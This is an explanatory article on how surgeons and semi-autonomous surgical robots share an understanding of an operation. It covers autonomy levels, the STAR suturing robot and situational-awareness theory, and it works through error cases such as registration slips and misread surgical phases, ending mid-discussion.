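# Shared situational awareness between surgeons and AI-guided robots

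## What does an AI-guided robot do in an operation, and what does the surgeon do?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds or moves instruments on or inside a patient's body. Most surgical robots in hospitals copy a surgeon's hand movements. A few carry out one step of an operation by themselves, such as milling a bone to fit an implant, while the surgeon watches and can stop them. In laboratories, robots have gone further and stitched bowel in live pigs.

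When a robot does part of an operation, the surgeon acts on an understanding of the patient, the plan and how far the operation has progressed. The robot acts on its own stored estimates of the same things, which can differ from the surgeon's understanding. Researchers who study teams define *situational awareness* as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Shared situational awareness* is the degree to which teammates have the same awareness of what they both need to know. How much shared awareness a surgeon and a robot need depends on how they divide the work.

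### The people in the room

A typical operating team has a surgeon, one or more assistants, an anaesthetist, a scrub nurse who hands over sterile instruments, and a circulating nurse who fetches supplies. In open surgery, the surgeon and assistants stand over the wound and are usually the only ones who can see into it. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and a camera, and the whole team can watch the camera picture on a screen.

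Robotic surgery then moved the surgeon away from the table, which changed what each member of the team could see even before any robot acted alone. With the da Vinci, the best-established surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console in a non-sterile part of the room, watches a three-dimensional image from inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. According to Yip and Das's *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), the assistants stay at the bedside, where they hold tissue aside, apply staples, and suction and rinse the operating site. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review from King's College London and several hospitals, reports that the console makes it harder for the surgeon to stay in contact with the rest of the team, especially when its design closes the surgeon off from the room.

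### Four ways to divide the control

Yip and Das distinguish four arrangements. The simplest is direct control, which on a robot usually means teleoperation, where the robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. The da Vinci works this way. Its software filters out hand tremor and scales down the surgeon's movements, but every movement starts with the surgeon. The surgeon watches the tissue and the instruments, much as in any other operation, and rarely has to wonder what the robot will do next.

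In shared control, the surgeon and robot both contribute to the same movement. For example, with the Mako, a robotic arm for knee and hip replacement, the surgeon pushes the cutting tool by hand, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the bone that the plan marks for removal. The surgeon also has to watch whether that edge is in the right place, because the resistance feels the same if it isn't.

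Supervised autonomy means the robot carries out a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop or correct it. With the TSolution One, another orthopaedic robot, software draws up a plan for each patient, the surgeon reviews it, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. The software starts the movements, and the surgeon judges whether the plan still fits the bone, whether the cutter is following it, and when to stop.

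Under full autonomy, a robot would plan and perform a whole operation without a surgeon. No surgical example exists. The closest example in *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) is the implanted pacemaker or defibrillator, which senses the heart and acts on it for years without a clinician's involvement. A surgeon would have nothing to watch during a fully autonomous operation, and all the checking would have to happen beforehand.

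Engineers also grade robots on a numbered scale, usually from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). In a common version, a level 1 robot steadies or guides the surgeon's hand while the surgeon stays in control, and a level 2 robot performs a task after the surgeon starts it. At level 3, the robot proposes strategies and the surgeon chooses or approves one. At level 4, it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision.

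Experts grade the same machine differently. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) places robotic bone milling at level 3 because the software generates a plan for the particular patient. Gumbs and colleagues place it at level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, cuts the tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has maintained since 2015 that the surgical robots it clears have no autonomy, since they need a surgeon's direct and continuous control.

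A surgeon therefore learns little from a level number about what to watch. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a more useful approach from an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, which splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. For the bone mill, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the result.

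### The robot's working cycle

A robot that acts on its own repeats a cycle of sensing, estimating the state of the operation, choosing an action, moving, and checking the result.

Sensing means collecting signals from cameras, force sensors, X-ray or ultrasound machines, and the position sensors in the robot's joints. In laparoscopic surgery, most of the information comes from a single camera inside the abdomen.

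The computer then uses those signals to estimate where the instrument tip is, where the tissue is, and what stage the operation has reached. The stored estimates, any confidence values attached to them, and the plan make up the robot's *situation model*, its working description of the operation at that moment. The term does not imply that the robot is conscious.

Registration produces one of the most important estimates. It aligns the scans, the robot's coordinates and the patient's body, so that software can find a point from one in the others. With ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot for knee replacement, a surgeon first fixes titanium pins in the patient's leg. A CT scan records the bone and the pins together, and software plans the cut on the scan. In the operating room, the system locates the pins and calculates the rotation and shift, three numbers each, that align the scanned pins with the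 real ones. It then uses the same six numbers to map every other point of the plan from the scan to the patient.

This works because bone keeps its shape, provided the leg stays still or something tracks its movement. Soft tissue bends, slides and swells, so six numbers for position and rotation can't describe a liver that has bent. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark test of software that matches a complete organ model from earlier scans to the partial view of a laparoscopic camera. Rigid methods, which allow only rotation and shift, did well when the organ had deformed little but lost accuracy when it had deformed more. In brain surgery, the skull gives a firm frame of reference but the brain moves inside it, so surgeons need fresh images during the operation.

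Registration gives the robot only positions. To help with the next step, the robot also needs an estimate of how far the operation has progressed, which surgical phase recognition provides. A surgical phase is a named stage of an operation, such as dissection or clipping. In the method described in *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, experts agree on a list of phases and mark them on recorded videos, and software then assigns images to those phases. Other models recognize smaller units, down to single gestures. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that many surgical models have been trained on only a few dozen operations, so their accuracy may not carry over to other patients and hospitals.

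Choosing an action can be very simple. A bone-milling robot moves to the next point on the path the surgeon approved. A robot working on soft tissue may have to compute a new path whenever the tissue moves, and some experimental robots use a learned model to choose each movement from the current camera image.

Then the motors move the instrument, sometimes too fast for a supervisor to help. Patients in eye surgery are mostly awake under sedation and may move without warning. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for a future eye robot to withdraw its tools within 200 milliseconds, about the time a person needs just to begin reacting.

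Finally, the system measures again and compares the result with the plan. If the two agree, the cycle starts over. If they don't, the robot can make a new plan, stop, or alert the surgeon.

### STAR: the cycle on living bowel

The best-known demonstration of this cycle on soft tissue is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two cut ends of bowel together. Surgeons call this join an anastomosis, and a badly spaced stitch can make it leak. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a laparoscopic version with two robot arms, one for the suturing tool and one for the cameras.

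STAR tracked markers on the bowel with a near-infrared camera and measured the shape of the tissue surface in three dimensions. A neural network estimated from the last two seconds of marker movement whether the tissue was moving with the animal's breath or had paused. During a pause, the software generated suture plans and discarded any that would make the tool collide with the tissue. The operator chose between even spacing and even spacing with extra stitches at the corners. The robot placed a stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, pulled the stitch tight and imaged the tissue again. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm from the plan, STAR alerted the operator to start and approve a new plan. When a stitch missed, the operator shifted the tool slightly and repeated the stitch.

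On artificial bowel, the researchers compared five joins made by STAR with four made by expert surgeons using ordinary laparoscopic tools and four made by surgeons using a da Vinci. STAR was more consistent and more accurate. The researchers then tested STAR on live pigs, using a surgeon's manual operation as the benchmark, and kept the animals alive for a week afterwards. The groups were small, and the review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports four pigs.

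STAR was only partly autonomous. Saeidi and colleagues report that it completed more than 83% of the suturing task by itself, while an earlier version, which worked on bowel held outside the body, had managed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. Living tissue inside the abdomen was harder to stitch. In the later live-animal tests, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, STAR placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt. The method relied on a person to notice the stitches that went wrong at first, about one in three.

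STAR planned from a three-dimensional surface it had measured. The operator did not see those measurements and supervised on a flat video picture, which the researchers considered sufficient for the job. Some of STAR's estimates were also wrong. Its breathing network correctly judged when the tissue started and stopped moving in 91.5% of tests on synthetic colon and in 90% of 60 samples from live pigs.

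### What robots do on their own in late 2026

Robots in hospitals already cut, burn and irradiate tissue without a hand on the tool. Gumbs and colleagues list laser eye surgery, bone milling and radiosurgery as examples. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then reshape the cornea. In radiosurgery, a robot aims beams of radiation at a tumour. In all of these procedures, the robot follows a programmed sequence under supervision. It has not learned the task from examples, so "AI-guided" overstates most of the autonomy used on patients today.

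In the fullest count, Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. Surgeons continuously control 42 of them. Four, including the AquaBeam, can run preprogrammed actions for a specific task. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a treatment map. Three others, used to mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles, can generate a plan for the individual patient. Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, for tasks like registration and moving the camera, and only 19 came with clinical test data.

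That count ends in December 2023, so it misses later developments in knee surgery. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies in March 2025, and ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Completes Acquisition of Monogram Technologies* gives early 2027 as the expected date of sale. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* reports that Monogram began a clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version in July 2025, after getting approval for a trial in India. On 6 November 2026 Zimmer Biomet (2026), which now owns the technology, announced a product category called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". The first label suggests more independence from the surgeon than the second, but a robot that works under a surgeon's guidance belongs under supervised autonomy, however much of the cutting it does.

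In soft-tissue surgery, by contrast, surgeons still control the da Vinci's camera and instruments, and autonomous surgery remains preclinical, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. The most complete result so far comes from SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins University robot that performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders outside any living body. Researchers there also use digital replicas to test how a robot copes with unfamiliar situations, as Health Data Management reported in November 2026 in *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms*. Yang and colleagues expect progress in laparoscopy to come from small tasks that a surgeon approves one by one, such as keeping the camera steady or holding an organ aside.

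News reports of robotic "firsts" often make it unclear what the robot did and what the surgeon did. In July 2026, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covered an experiment at the University of California San Diego. Despite its headline, the New York Sun's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) explains that surgeons controlled the robots' movements remotely. The experiment was a first for humanoid teleoperation and had no bearing on autonomy. Some projects include both teleoperation and AI guidance. In a heart-valve study that Penza and colleagues describe, researchers implanted a valve in an animal by teleoperation but tested AI-guided positioning only in an artificial model.

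Surgeons may even do less of the supervising. In their section of the article by Yang and colleagues, eye surgeons argue that having a surgeon move the robot from one step to the next would cancel many of the benefits of automation. They suggest that the robot's own software, or trained staff who are not surgeons, could watch for the moment to stop, so that each patient would not need a surgeon's full attention.

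A surgeon at a da Vinci console knows what the instruments are about to do because the surgeon's own hands control them. When a robot moves the instruments itself, the surgeon has to get that knowledge another way. The robot positions a cutter using its registration of the bone, or a needle using its last measurement of the bowel. If that position estimate is off by a few millimetres, the movement may look just as smooth. A surgeon who no longer makes each movement, but has to decide whether to allow the next one, therefore needs to know what estimate the robot is using.

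## What does it mean for a surgeon and a robot to share an understanding?

A surgeon and a robot can understand other things differently besides the position of a cutter or needle. Suppose a surgeon is removing a gallbladder through keyhole cuts with a robot's help. One robot arm holds the gallbladder up and out of the way, and another places clips. The surgeon dissects, separating the tissues until the parts to be cut are exposed. This arrangement is hypothetical, but it is a small step beyond SRT-H, which did the clipping and cutting on gallbladders outside the body.

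The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. The surgeon uncovers the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and the robot seals each with clips before the surgeon cuts them. The common bile duct has to stay intact, because a clip across it would block this flow. When inflammation has stuck the tissues together, the two ducts can look alike.

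### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers who study awareness at work start from a definition that Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, published in 1988. It divides awareness into three levels, which are perception, understanding and projection. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review written largely with military teams in mind, bases its account of shared awareness on the same levels.

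In the gallbladder operation, perception means seeing a pale tube running from the neck of the gallbladder. Understanding means recognising the tube as the cystic duct and realising that it isn't ready to be clipped, because fat still hides its far end. Projection means expecting that another minute of dissection will expose the artery, and that the duct might tear if the robot pulls harder. A trainee watching the same screen could perceive everything the surgeon does without understanding it or anticipating what might happen next.

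The levels don't have to come in order. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues note in *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing theories, that Endsley has objected to people reading her model as a linear sequence from seeing to predicting. For example, a surgeon who expects the artery to lie above the duct looks there first, and may assume that the first likely structure there is the artery.

### Team awareness and shared awareness

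Endsley and others extended the idea to teams in two ways. *Team situational awareness* is the degree to which each teammate has the awareness their role requires. *Shared situational awareness* is narrower, because it compares teammates' awareness only of what both need to know. The National Academies stress that information held by one teammate is no use if the person who needs it doesn't have it.

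An ordinary operating team can have shared awareness without team awareness. Suppose the surgeon and the anaesthetist correctly agree on the two things they both need to know, which are how much blood the patient has lost and how long the operation has left. But the anaesthetist hasn't noticed that the pump delivering the anaesthetic is nearly empty, so the patient may begin to wake. Because the surgeon doesn't need to track the pump, this lapse leaves their team awareness incomplete without affecting their shared awareness.

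Team awareness can also be high while shared awareness is poor. Suppose the surgeon and the anaesthetist each need to know ten facts, including two that both need. They are right about everything except that the anaesthetist believes the operation has forty minutes left when the surgeon is about to close. Together they have nineteen of the twenty pieces of awareness their roles require, but they agree on only one of the two shared facts. The anaesthetist gives another dose of a long-acting drug, and the patient is slow to wake. Team awareness can't be perfect while shared awareness is poor, because two people who are right about everything their roles require must agree on the facts they share.

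### Mental models and common ground

A mental model is lasting knowledge of how something works. For example, a surgeon might know that the robot relaxes its grip when the pull on the tissue passes a set limit. The surgeon's situation model covers what is happening now, such as the grip relaxing. The surgeon needs the mental model to interpret what is happening. If the gallbladder sags a little, a surgeon who knows about the limit will conclude that the robot is protecting the tissue, but one who doesn't may conclude that the robot has lost its hold.

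*The importance of shared mental models and shared situation awareness* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2012) treats mental models and situational awareness as the two cornerstones of a team's shared understanding. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, at a US Navy training centre, proposed a model of how a team turns shared mental models into team awareness during a task. Two surgeons who trained together can often interpret the same screen the same way without speaking, but a surgeon and a robot have less in common. The National Academies point out that people and AI systems gather information through very different sensors and probably interpret it through quite different mental models, so giving both the same camera picture doesn't guarantee that they will interpret it the same way.

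The line between lasting knowledge and awareness of the moment also depends on whether roles are fixed. When a person and a machine have fixed jobs, who does what is stable and can be part of a mental model. The National Academies argue that once they can pass tasks back and forth, both have to keep track of who is doing what as they work. If the surgeon can take over the clip applier, learning in training that the robot places the clips is not enough, because that may change within minutes.

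A third term, *common ground*, comes from the study of conversation. *Common ground and coordination in joint activity* defines it as the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people working together share, and says that everyone who takes part accepts some responsibility for building it and repairing it when it fails. The National Academies treat the term as another name for shared situational awareness, and add that some researchers have found that it is hard to apply and has few measures.

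Shared awareness requires only that the surgeon's and robot's models of the situation match, which can happen by luck. In conversation, a fact counts as common ground only if each speaker can also take for granted that the other has it. A surgeon who agrees with the robot about which tube is the cystic duct, but cannot tell that they agree, has shared awareness without common ground and has good reason to hesitate before allowing the clip. The duty to repair misunderstandings is also harder to transfer to a machine. A colleague who notices a misunderstanding will usually speak up, but a robot will do so only if its designers have given it a way to detect the problem and an alert to send.

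### What "awareness" can mean for a robot

In the gallbladder operation, the robot's situation model might include the position of a tube, the label "cystic duct" with 92% confidence, a plan to place two clips, and a prediction of where the tube will be after the next pull. Detecting the tube corresponds roughly to Endsley's level of perception, labelling it to a kind of understanding, and predicting its movement to projection.

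The 92% helps the surgeon only if the robot's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right. Nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If the robot gives 92% for every tube it sees but gets a third of them wrong, the surgeon would do better to ignore the number.

The National Academies describe three situation models that an AI teammate may need. The first covers the task's goals, plans, and progress, and who is doing what. The second covers the human teammate, such as whether the surgeon is still dissecting near where the next clip should go. The third covers the AI system itself. A robot with a model of its own limits could lower its confidence when blood smears the camera lens and ask the surgeon to take over. The National Academies call this "self-awareness" but say the term does not imply any form of consciousness. They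 leave open whether a model of the human teammate improves an AI system's performance.

Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, similarly divides the awareness that a human-AI team needs into awareness of the task, of the agents and of the teamwork between them. A surgeon could follow the anatomy perfectly but lack awareness of the agents, by not knowing that the robot's view is blocked, or of the teamwork, by not knowing that the robot is waiting for permission.

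Many researchers would object that a machine has no awareness to share. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* describes an approach from psychology in which awareness can exist only in people's minds. Stanton and colleagues, who attribute awareness to machines, acknowledge that the idea is controversial, citing Endsley. If the objectors are right, a surgeon and a robot cannot share awareness, because only the surgeon has any.

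The term *situation model* avoids part of this objection, because a surgeon's belief about the position of the bowel and STAR's stored measurement of its surface can match or differ whether or not STAR experiences anything. But it leaves another part unanswered. A surgeon knows that injuring the common bile duct can lead to leaking bile, infection and a second operation, and so stops at the slightest doubt. For the robot, the label "common bile duct" has only the consequences its software attaches to it. If the software's only rule is to forbid clips on anything it labels as the common bile duct, the robot may still clip a tube that is 40% likely to be that duct, where the surgeon would have stopped. The two could agree on every label and probability and still differ over what those probabilities mean for the patient, which is the second of Endsley's levels.

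### What both need to know about the operation

Neither the surgeon nor the robot would work better with all of the other's information. Information belongs in their shared understanding if a mistake about it by one can make the other's next action wrong. For the gallbladder operation, this rule divides the information roughly as follows.

| | Both need it | Only the surgeon needs it | Only the robot needs it |
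|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | Where the two ducts and the artery lie; how fragile the tissue is | Medical history, medicines, what the patient consented to | The numbers that convert positions in the camera image into positions for the arms |
| **Plan** | What to clip, in what order and with how many clips; what has to be exposed first | When to give up on keyhole surgery and open the abdomen | The path of each arm |
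| **Current state** | What is exposed, clipped or bleeding; who controls each instrument | What the anaesthetist has just reported | Joint angles and motor loads |
| **Goal** | What this step should achieve; that leaving a doubtful tube alone is better than clipping it | Why this patient needs the operation | The formula for comparing possible clip positions |

A robot can have correct information about the patient, the plan and the current state and still act against the surgeon's goal. Suppose the surgeon and the robot have both correctly identified that the cystic duct is exposed. The surgeon pauses to check the anatomy again, because certainty is worth the delay. The robot moves to clip the duct as soon as it is exposed, because its designers rewarded its software for finishing steps promptly.

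The information that the surgeon and the robot each need also changes during the operation. While the robot holds the gallbladder, only the robot needs the exact tension on the tissue. If the surgeon takes over the grip, the surgeon needs it immediately. The National Academies say research is still needed on how much shared awareness people need with AI systems, and how that depends on whether the division of tasks is fixed or flexible. Human-factors specialists have systematic methods for working out what each role requires at each level of awareness, and designing a real robot would require that analysis instead of the rough table above.

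### Agreement and accuracy

The surgeon's and the robot's situation models can agree and both be wrong. For example, the robot may have moved its clip applier up to the common bile duct while both it and the surgeon misidentify the duct as the same other structure.

If the surgeon and the robot both identify the tube correctly, the robot backs away and the operation goes on.

If only the surgeon has identified the tube correctly, the robot's software has mislabelled it as the cystic duct and the clip applier starts to close. The surgeon has the authority to stop it, but has to find out which label the robot is using before the applier closes fully.

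If only the robot has identified the tube correctly, the surgeon mistakes it for the cystic duct and orders the robot to clip it. Because the robot takes orders from the surgeon, the patient's safety depends on whether the robot can refuse or warn, and on whether the surgeon takes the warning seriously. Supervised autonomy is designed to catch the robot's mistakes and offers much less protection against the surgeon's.

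If the surgeon and the robot are wrong in the same way, the robot proposes a clip, the surgeon sees what he or she expected, and the clip goes on. Their situation models agree, so a screen comparing them would show a perfect match. Only a check independent of both, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts taken with injected dye, could reveal the error.

*Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009), a study of US and British military personnel in a rescue exercise, gives a more realistic illustration, in which two people are each partly right. One person reports five of seven true facts and adds two false ones. The other reports four of the seven and adds one of the same false ones. They share three true facts and one false one, and there is one true fact that neither reports. In the gallbladder operation, that missing fact might be a second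 artery that the surgeon hasn't noticed and the robot hasn't labelled. Such a gap is at least as hard to find as a shared mistake, because neither side has even a wrong answer to question.

Researchers disagree about whether two teammates who make the same mistake have shared awareness. Saner and colleagues report that Jones and Endsley counted this as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues themselves count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. Under their definition, "shared" always means something good, but a surgeon and a robot who both mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct fall in the same class as a pair who openly disagree, even though open disagreement is much easier to catch. The definition used here follows Jones and Endsley in leaving out accuracy, so the degree of shared awareness is not enough to determine whether the clip is in the right place.

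### The same awareness, or only compatible awareness?

*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues) argues that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools, and that its members need compatible views rather than the same awareness. In its example of a fire crew, a firefighter sees on a handheld analyser that a toxic gas is above a threshold and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the gas is a danger to the crew, and changes tactics. The crew is safe even though the commander never sees the reading, and the firefighter doesn't need to know the commander's plan to get out.

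They describe the analyser as having awareness in the limited sense that it holds information relevant to the situation. They even concede that the analyser might be perceiving, the firefighter understanding and the commander projecting, with each performing one of Endsley's levels.

Endsley's supporters have a good answer to the fire crew example. Shared awareness was meant to cover only what both teammates need to know, and the commander didn't need the reading. The National Academies, who draw heavily on Endsley's work, ask that teammates have a consistent picture only of the information relevant to their shared goals. They also want each person's display tailored to their role, to prevent overload.

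Stanton and colleagues go further in their review, arguing that even the overlap in two people's awareness isn't really the same for both. When air traffic control gives an instruction, the pilot who is flying uses it to steer and the pilot who is monitoring uses it to check, so each fits it into a different understanding. Stanton and colleagues call this a transaction in awareness rather than a sharing of it. The gallbladder operation has many such transactions. For example, the news that the duct is exposed leads the surgeon to re-check the anatomy and the robot to calculate a clip position. Endsley's framework can account for most of this too, because it sets out each role's needs separately at each level. It can treat the duct's exposure as a fact the surgeon and robot share, and list what each does with that fact separately.

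The disagreement about tools is harder to settle. Stanton and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how airline pilots slow down for landing. The aircraft had to slow in steps from 245 knots to 128, with a change to the wing flaps or slats at each step. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up in advance and mark them with small pointers, called speed bugs, on the rim of the airspeed dial. They then don't have to remember the speeds. If a researcher stopped the flight to test their memory of them, the pilots would probably score poorly. Stanton and colleagues ask whether that means the pilots' awareness is poor. They would say that the speed bugs hold part of it.

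A surgeon could rely in the same way on a coloured band that marks a safe distance from the common bile duct on the screen, without needing to know the band's width in millimetres. But if the band is in the wrong place because the tissue has moved since the robot last measured it, only the surgeon's own knowledge of the anatomy can reveal the error. Endsley's insistence that the person who needs information must have it therefore matters more in surgery than in the cockpit, where the pointers stay where the pilot put them.

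The two sides also explain accidents differently. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't understand why or what the aircraft was doing, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean. On the usual account, the pilot lost situational awareness. Stanton and colleagues argue that the whole system lost it, starting when the frozen tubes sent false data to the cockpit, and that blaming one person hides the failed exchanges between the instruments and the crew. If a surgeon misplaced a clip, an investigator following their approach would ask what the robot's display had shown the surgeon, as well as what the surgeon had failed to notice. Endsley, who has spent much of her career on the design of displays, would presumably ask that too.

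The evidence for the distributed view is mostly descriptive. In the original paper, Stanton and colleagues watched crews in a simulated operations room of a Royal Navy frigate and interviewed an expert about each kind of threat. They mapped 64 pieces of knowledge that the work required and picked out the twelve with the most connections. Identifying targets drew on five of the twelve, and engaging them drew on ten. Most of the information that the crew shared passed through two officers. The study shows convincingly that knowledge was spread unevenly over the team, and *Is it really better to share?* (2010) uses further case studies to make the same point. But nobody in the dispute denies that awareness differs between teammates, and the frigate study didn't compare teams that shared more with teams that shared less. Its most practical claim is that extra communication can hurt by causing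 delay, bringing in irrelevant matters and misplacing emphasis, but this was a proposal that the researchers had yet to test.

In the later review, Stanton and colleagues are more conciliatory and conclude that no theory is best for every problem. Salas, who had worked on shared mental models in the Navy, is a co-author.

Much of the dispute between Endsley and Stanton disappears when the question is whether the surgeon's and the robot's situation models could both be true. "Check the anatomy again" and a set of clip coordinates can both be correct, so they are compatible and don't need to be the same. But a single tube can't be both the cystic duct and the common bile duct. If the surgeon and the robot disagree about which it is, Stanton would call their views incompatible, Endsley would call them unshared, and both would expect trouble.

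Suppose instead that the robot's situation model omits something the surgeon knows, such as a small artery that has started to bleed behind the gallbladder. Nothing in the robot's model contradicts the surgeon's, yet the robot goes on pulling and makes the bleeding worse. Stanton and colleagues could reply that compatible awareness also has to be enough for each party to do its job, and that the robot's wasn't. But then someone has to list in advance what the surgeon and the robot each need to know, and which of those things they both need. Endsley's definition of shared awareness starts from that same list.

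## How do their understandings come apart, and how does that lead to errors?

Even if the designers of the gallbladder robot draw up that list correctly, the surgeon's and the robot's situation models can diverge during the operation. Some divergences arise because the robot has a wrong or outdated estimate of where something is in the patient's body. Others arise when the surgeon or the robot decides to do something new and the other's model doesn't change. A divergence injures the patient only if the surgeon or the robot acts on the wrong model and nobody stops the action in time.

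### Registration that is wrong or slips

Spine surgery is a clear example because the robot works from a scan and the margins for error are small. In a typical setup, the surgeon clamps a small frame with reflective markers to one vertebra. A camera tracks the frame, and the software calculates the spine's position as if the frame and the spine always move together. A robot arm holds a guide tube at the planned position and angle, and the surgeon drills and places a screw through it. If an assistant leans on the frame and turns it by 2 degrees, the software turns its whole estimate of the spine by 2 degrees, although the patient hasn't moved.

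A rotation error in the registration shifts each point in proportion to its distance from the centre of rotation. The shift is twice that distance times the sine of half the angle. With a 2° rotation about the frame, a target 100 mm away shifts by 2 × 100 × sin 1°, or about 3.5 mm, while a point 10 mm away shifts by only about 0.35 mm. A surgeon who checks the registration by touching a bony landmark beside the frame will therefore find it almost perfect, and would need to check near the target to detect the error there.

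Whether a 3.5 mm shift matters depends on the width of the pedicle, the short bridge of bone that the screw passes through. It sits beside the canal that holds the spinal cord and nerves. Surgeons commonly grade screws on the Gertzbein-Robbins scale. They usually accept grade A, where the screw lies wholly inside the pedicle, and grade B, where it sticks out by less than 2 mm. Suppose a screw 6 mm thick is centered in a pedicle 8 mm wide, leaving 1 mm of bone on each side. A sideways shift of 3.5 mm would push the screw 2.5 mm out of the bone, which is grade C. If it sticks out on the inner side, it may press on the cord or a nerve.

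Rampersaud, Simon and Foley calculated a stricter margin in *Accuracy requirements for image-guided spinal pedicle screw placement* (2001) by comparing the sizes of pedicles and screws. A screw could be off by 3.8 mm and stay inside the bone at the lowest lumbar vertebra, where pedicles are wide, but there was no room for error at the fifth thoracic vertebra. The same bump to the frame could therefore be harmless in the lower back but lead to spinal cord damage between the shoulder blades.

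Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that experienced surgeons recognise subtle misalignments and compensate for them, while current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration. They add that even sophisticated systems commonly produce registration errors larger than surgeons can accept. Software that checks the alignment automatically isn't yet a reliable safeguard. One program failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the narrow application its developers built it for.

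The surgeon has several chances to catch the error, although people are not good at judging a registration by eye. Before drilling, the surgeon can touch a landmark near the target and compare it with the screen. An X-ray with the drill in place shows the drill's actual position. After drilling, the surgeon can feel the walls of the hole with a thin probe, and a last X-ray can reveal a misplaced screw while it is still easy to remove. These checks work because they examine the anatomy without relying on the robot's registration.

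Cho and colleagues note that virtual safety boundaries, such as the edge where the Mako's arm resists, are only as accurate as the alignment between the robot and the patient. If that alignment is off by 3.5 mm, the tool can reach the nerve without crossing the boundary meant to protect it.

### Tissue that moves after the scan

A registration that is accurate at the start can become wrong when the patient's tissue moves. When a neurosurgeon opens the skull, fluid drains and the brain sinks, sometimes by a centimetre or more. The robot's coordinates still fit the skull, so a landmark check on the bone doesn't detect the shift. The surgeon can't see that a tumour below the surface has moved. If the robot then guides a needle to the tumour's position on the scan, the needle may miss the tumour or hit a blood vessel that has moved into its path.

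In the gallbladder operation, the surgeon and the robot keep moving the tissue. Suppose the robot measures the position of the cystic duct, and the surgeon's instrument then blocks the camera for twenty seconds. The robot can't take a new measurement during that time, so it keeps the old one. Meanwhile the surgeon frees some tissue and the duct swings a few millimetres to the left. The robot moves its clip applier to the old position, where the jaws may close on the artery or on only half of the duct. A half-closed duct can leak bile into the abdomen after the operation.

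The best time to catch an outdated measurement is just before the robot moves, by taking a new image, as STAR did after each stitch. A robot could also record the age of each measurement and not place a clip if the measurement is more than a second or two old. Where new images are hard to get, engineers can enlarge the safety margin. Cho and colleagues describe a method for brain surgery that combines uncertainty about a structure's outline with a prediction of how far the brain will shift, and marks the whole resulting volume as risky. However, a larger forbidden zone may cover tissue the surgeon needs to reach.

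### A phase the software misreads

Even when the robot has every position right, it can misjudge how far the operation has progressed. Suppose surgeons in the software's training videos often rinsed the area just before clipping the duct. In this operation, the surgeon rinses early to clear some blood, and the software changes its label from "dissection" to "clipping".

The robot now does what would help during clipping. It relaxes its pull on the gallbladder so that the duct lies straight, and brings in the clip applier. But the surgeon has gone back to dissecting and is relying on the pull to keep the tissue taut. The tissue goes slack and falls against the cutting instrument, which nicks the artery and causes bleeding before the robot has placed any clips.

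The surgeon could catch the mistake if the screen showed the current phase and the robot gave a moment's warning before it changed its grip. For any step that is hard to undo, the designers could also require more than a phase label, such as having the robot wait until the surgeon confirms that dissection is complete. That adds a button press to every operation, but the delay is small because a surgeon clips the duct only once per patient.

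### A plan the surgeon abandons

The surgeon may also change the plan while the robot continues with the old one. For example, during the gallbladder operation, the surgeon may be unable to tell the two ducts apart because the tissue is so inflamed, and decide to X-ray the bile ducts before clipping anything.

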